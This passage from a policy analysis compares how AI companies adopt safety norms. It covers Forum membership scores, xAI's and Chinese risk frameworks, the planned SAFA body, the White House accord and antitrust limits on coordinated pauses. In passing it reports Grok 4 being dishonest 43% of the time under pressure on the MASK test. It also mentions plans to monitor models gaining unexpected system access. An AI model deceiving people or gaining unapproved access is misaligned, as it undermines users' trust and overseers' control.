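| Forum members | 6 | 74.4% | 6.9 points |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% | 11.4 points |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 15.6 points |
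| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 6.4 points |

Forum members' scores were higher than those of the other ten companies, and also closer together. The narrower spread fits the prediction that norms make companies alike. However, the other ten are a more varied group, ranging from Apple to the data-labelling company Scale AI, so their scores would probably have differed more even if norms had no effect.

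Labelling of AI-generated images and audio is a better comparison. Several companies had developed a common technical standard for recording where a file came from. Eight of the sixteen companies made image or audio models, and they averaged 83.9% on the labelling commitment, higher than the average for all sixteen on any other commitment. Six of the eight sat on the standard's steering committee. Apple, which did not, scored zero, so the other seven averaged about 96%. Companies that shared the standard seem to have behaved similarly, but Stability AI, which was also unaffiliated with it, must have scored at least about 70% for the eight to average 83.9%.

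Protecting model weights was the weakest area, and eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure is probably right, because with eleven zeros and a highest score of 66.7% the average can't exceed 20.8%. Anthropic was the only company to describe a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Companies have a good reason to keep security measures secret, so those that scored zero may have protections they don't disclose. But at least one company published something for each of the three security indicators, which suggests that others could have done so.

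This result fits neither prediction well. Where norms were weak, most companies were alike in disclosing nothing, which they could do without looking at one another, so similar omissions are poor evidence of copying. Market incentives also produced similarity, since all sixteen companies had a commercial reason to report what their models could do, and all of them did.

### Does joining the Forum make a company more careful?

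The Forum may have raised its members' scores. It publishes technical reports partly to help them meet voluntary commitments, and its members have agreed to share information about risks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that few details of how that agreement works are public. Outsiders therefore can't check how much the members learn from it.

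Part of the difference between the groups comes from the scoring, which gave companies a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Seven companies earned that point, mostly because they belonged to the Forum. If those seven were all six members and one outsider, removing the point would only narrow the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 32.

Selection is a more serious problem. The Forum was set up for companies that build the most advanced models and have already shown some commitment to safety, so its members would probably have scored well before they joined. Members also tend to have more money and staff. Some of the other ten companies hardly develop models themselves, which makes it harder for them to earn points for measures such as protecting model weights.

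Signing early does not by itself explain the gap. Inflection was the only company in the July 2023 group that was outside the Forum, and it scored 36.7%, about the same as several companies that signed later. But Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, nine months before the scoring period ended, so its low score may reflect the loss of staff rather than its lack of membership.

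Amazon and Meta provide the most promising test, because they joined the Forum in May 2024, ten months after its founders created it. Each scored 66.7%, compared with an average of 78.3% for the four founders. The founders' longer membership could explain the gap, and so could the founders' stronger interest in safety. A researcher could separate these explanations by scoring Amazon's and Meta's conduct before and after they joined. Wang and colleagues scored each company once, so their study shows that members disclose more than other companies, but not that membership is the reason.

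### Developers outside the Forum

Labs outside the Forum can choose which of its members' habits to adopt. Most leading labs set thresholds for what a model can do. xAI also published a safety framework, but its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) set limits on how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. xAI aimed for the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say something it doesn't believe when pressured.

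These numbers are easier to check than an "acceptable" level of risk, but the honesty limit is so lenient that Grok 4 met it with a dishonesty rate of 43%. No other leading lab appears to have used this limit, which is evidence that labs differ where norms are weak. But xAI published its belated system card for Grok 4 after public criticism from researchers at other labs. Informal norms evidently had some influence on xAI's disclosures, even though the company did not belong to the Forum.

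Cohere went further in rejecting the usual approach. Its 2025 framework concentrates on risks to the businesses that use its models, such as data leaks and insecure code, and gives much less space to hypothetical catastrophes, which partly explains its last place in SaferAI's scoring. Cohere has not copied its rivals, but whether it is ignoring a fashion or missing something they have seen depends on how high the catastrophic risk from current models is.

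The French lab Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework but was not among the twelve companies METR listed in December 2025. It did sign the European code of practice, which requires developers of the most capable models to have a framework but doesn't always require them to publish it in full. The lack of a public document therefore doesn't prove that Mistral doesn't have one. In November 2026 Mistral also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration, along with Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies that signed agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

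### China's developers

Chinese developers face stronger law on some risks but weaker norms on others. Public AI services in China must register with the authorities and pass tests, many of which concern prohibited political and social content. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. These rules make companies' content filters similar even if the companies ignore one another, but a model could pass the tests and still help somebody with a cyberattack.

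Norms on catastrophic risk are newer. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, tracks them in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024. The commitments cover safety teams, testing by simulated attackers, and transparency, much as the Seoul promise does, but do not require companies to publish capability thresholds. Zhipu, the only mainland Chinese developer among the original Seoul signatories, was not on METR's list of companies with frameworks a year later.

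In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework that developers could adopt. It sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Many of its categories match those in Western frameworks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Western frameworks probably influenced it, since they had been public for almost two years, but Chinese and Western researchers also read the same scientific literature, which could explain some of the overlap.

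*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the laboratory's later tests of Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line, but for biological and chemical risks the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed a yellow one. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic reached similarly uncertain conclusions about their own models. The laboratory ran its own evaluations, so the agreement is better evidence of a shared difficulty in ruling out danger than of copying. But the laboratory was not deciding whether to release these models, and its findings did not bind the companies making that decision.

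In China, Baidu also probably copied a competitor's release decision. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued for keeping model weights private. On 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after DeepSeek released the weights of R1, Baidu announced that it would make its next Ernie models open. Commercial pressure is the obvious explanation, though Baidu may also have changed its view of the risks. The decision still affected safety, because a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

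Labs outside the Forum therefore vary more than its members do in what they publish and how they define danger. It is less clear whether they also rely more on rivals when they decide what is safe. Baidu's change of policy is consistent with that, but companies that disclose little leave few records to check.

### A standards body still without a launch

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that by late September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI planned to create an industry body without government oversight, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

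According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members thought had too few resources.

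The White House had earlier considered a joint public-private regulator. That plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to join the first round of assessments. A standard that leaves out some of the leading labs would do less to reassure the others that their rivals were being careful.

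If SAFA accredits only a few auditors, or tells them all to use the same tests, it could recreate the weakness that Irregular's customers shared. The pool of experts is small. For example, Beth Barnes, who was under discussion as a possible scientific adviser, founded METR, which already evaluates models for some of the labs. Some of the people under discussion had not yet been approached.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' model for SAFA was FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. But FINRA is closer to the nuclear case than to Responsible Care. Most American brokers who deal with the public must belong to it by law, it can fine members or ban people from the business, and a government agency supervises it. The reported plans for SAFA include nothing comparable. If companies could leave SAFA whenever a standard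 became inconvenient, it would resemble FINRA but lack the powers that make FINRA effective.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, external audits and supervision by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories include three companies that were not among those planning SAFA (Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI), but none of the Chinese developers.

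The accord is only 308 words long. In a comparison carried by KSL, Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), notes that the 2023 commitments included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the accord lacks. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". A critical commentary, *Incumbent Advantage*, points out that the accord uses "should" throughout and sets no penalties. It also claims that every signatory already had all the required controls, which would mean the accord changed nothing.

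That last claim looks doubtful, because in December the companies were still setting dates for some of the controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they met administration officials on 3 December and agreed that by the end of the month they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would monitor whether their models gain access to systems in unexpected ways. They were to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" for a board committee to meet and review compliance by the same date. A committee could therefore meet before the company had settled the standards it was supposed to review.

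| | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO and staff from other plants | Each company | An internal team and an external auditor, both still to come at some companies |
| Who learns the result | Other operators' chief executives and the insurer | The trade association | A board committee; no stated duty to publish |
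| Cost of a bad result | Higher premiums and pressure on directors | None in practice | None stated |
| Government power behind it | The NRC could close a plant | Pollution law, but no power to enforce the industry's codes | Some state laws, but no federal law on frontier AI safety |

With real auditors, the accord would be stricter than Responsible Care was in the 1990s. But each company hires its own auditor, and Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, warns in KSL's report that companies can put pressure on the people who evaluate them. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them and be verifiable by the public. The December deadlines make the accord more precise but do little to help the public verify compliance, because people may learn that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found.

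States may provide stronger sanctions. Tam explains in *United States* that California already requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Several bills in Congress would require audits and testing before release, but none had become law by late November.

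Norms can also come from outside government. On 4 December King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace to executives from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One principle is that developers and the businesses using their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The principles have industry support but are not intended to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which already read each other's rules most closely, are involved in all four efforts (SAFA, the accord, the Paris call and these principles), so they are likely to have a large influence on whatever norms emerge.

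### What competitors may agree on

American antitrust law treats some kinds of safety cooperation much more favourably than others. Courts condemn certain agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by weighing benefits against harm to competition. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists shared tests, incident reports and technical standards among the forms of cooperation that could make labs safer. A joint pause is the hardest case because the law treats agreements that restrict output harshly.

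Existing antitrust protections don't fully cover an agreement to pause. A law that encourages joint research expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that their statement doesn't necessarily extend to the pace of development or the timing of releases. Broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024.

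The labs disagree about how much this matters. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Lehane of OpenAI saw no need for one just to talk about safety. They may have had different conversations in mind. Comparing tests is probably already lawful, but agreeing on how fast to improve models might not be. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown.

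Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the combination could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

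Legal uncertainty can discourage cooperation that a court would allow. Felstead suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. Musk has since proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Labs would first want to be sure that regulators wouldn't mistake this testing for a way to coordinate launches.

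The law is much less strict about copying. A company that sees a rival's public announcement and independently decides to do the same has not made an agreement, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not illegal. Anthropic can therefore delay a model because OpenAI has publicly paused, but the two companies take a legal risk if they discuss it first and agree to pause together. Watching one another is the legally safest way for labs to coordinate their pace, although a lab that only watches learns less about its rivals' reasons than one that can ask.
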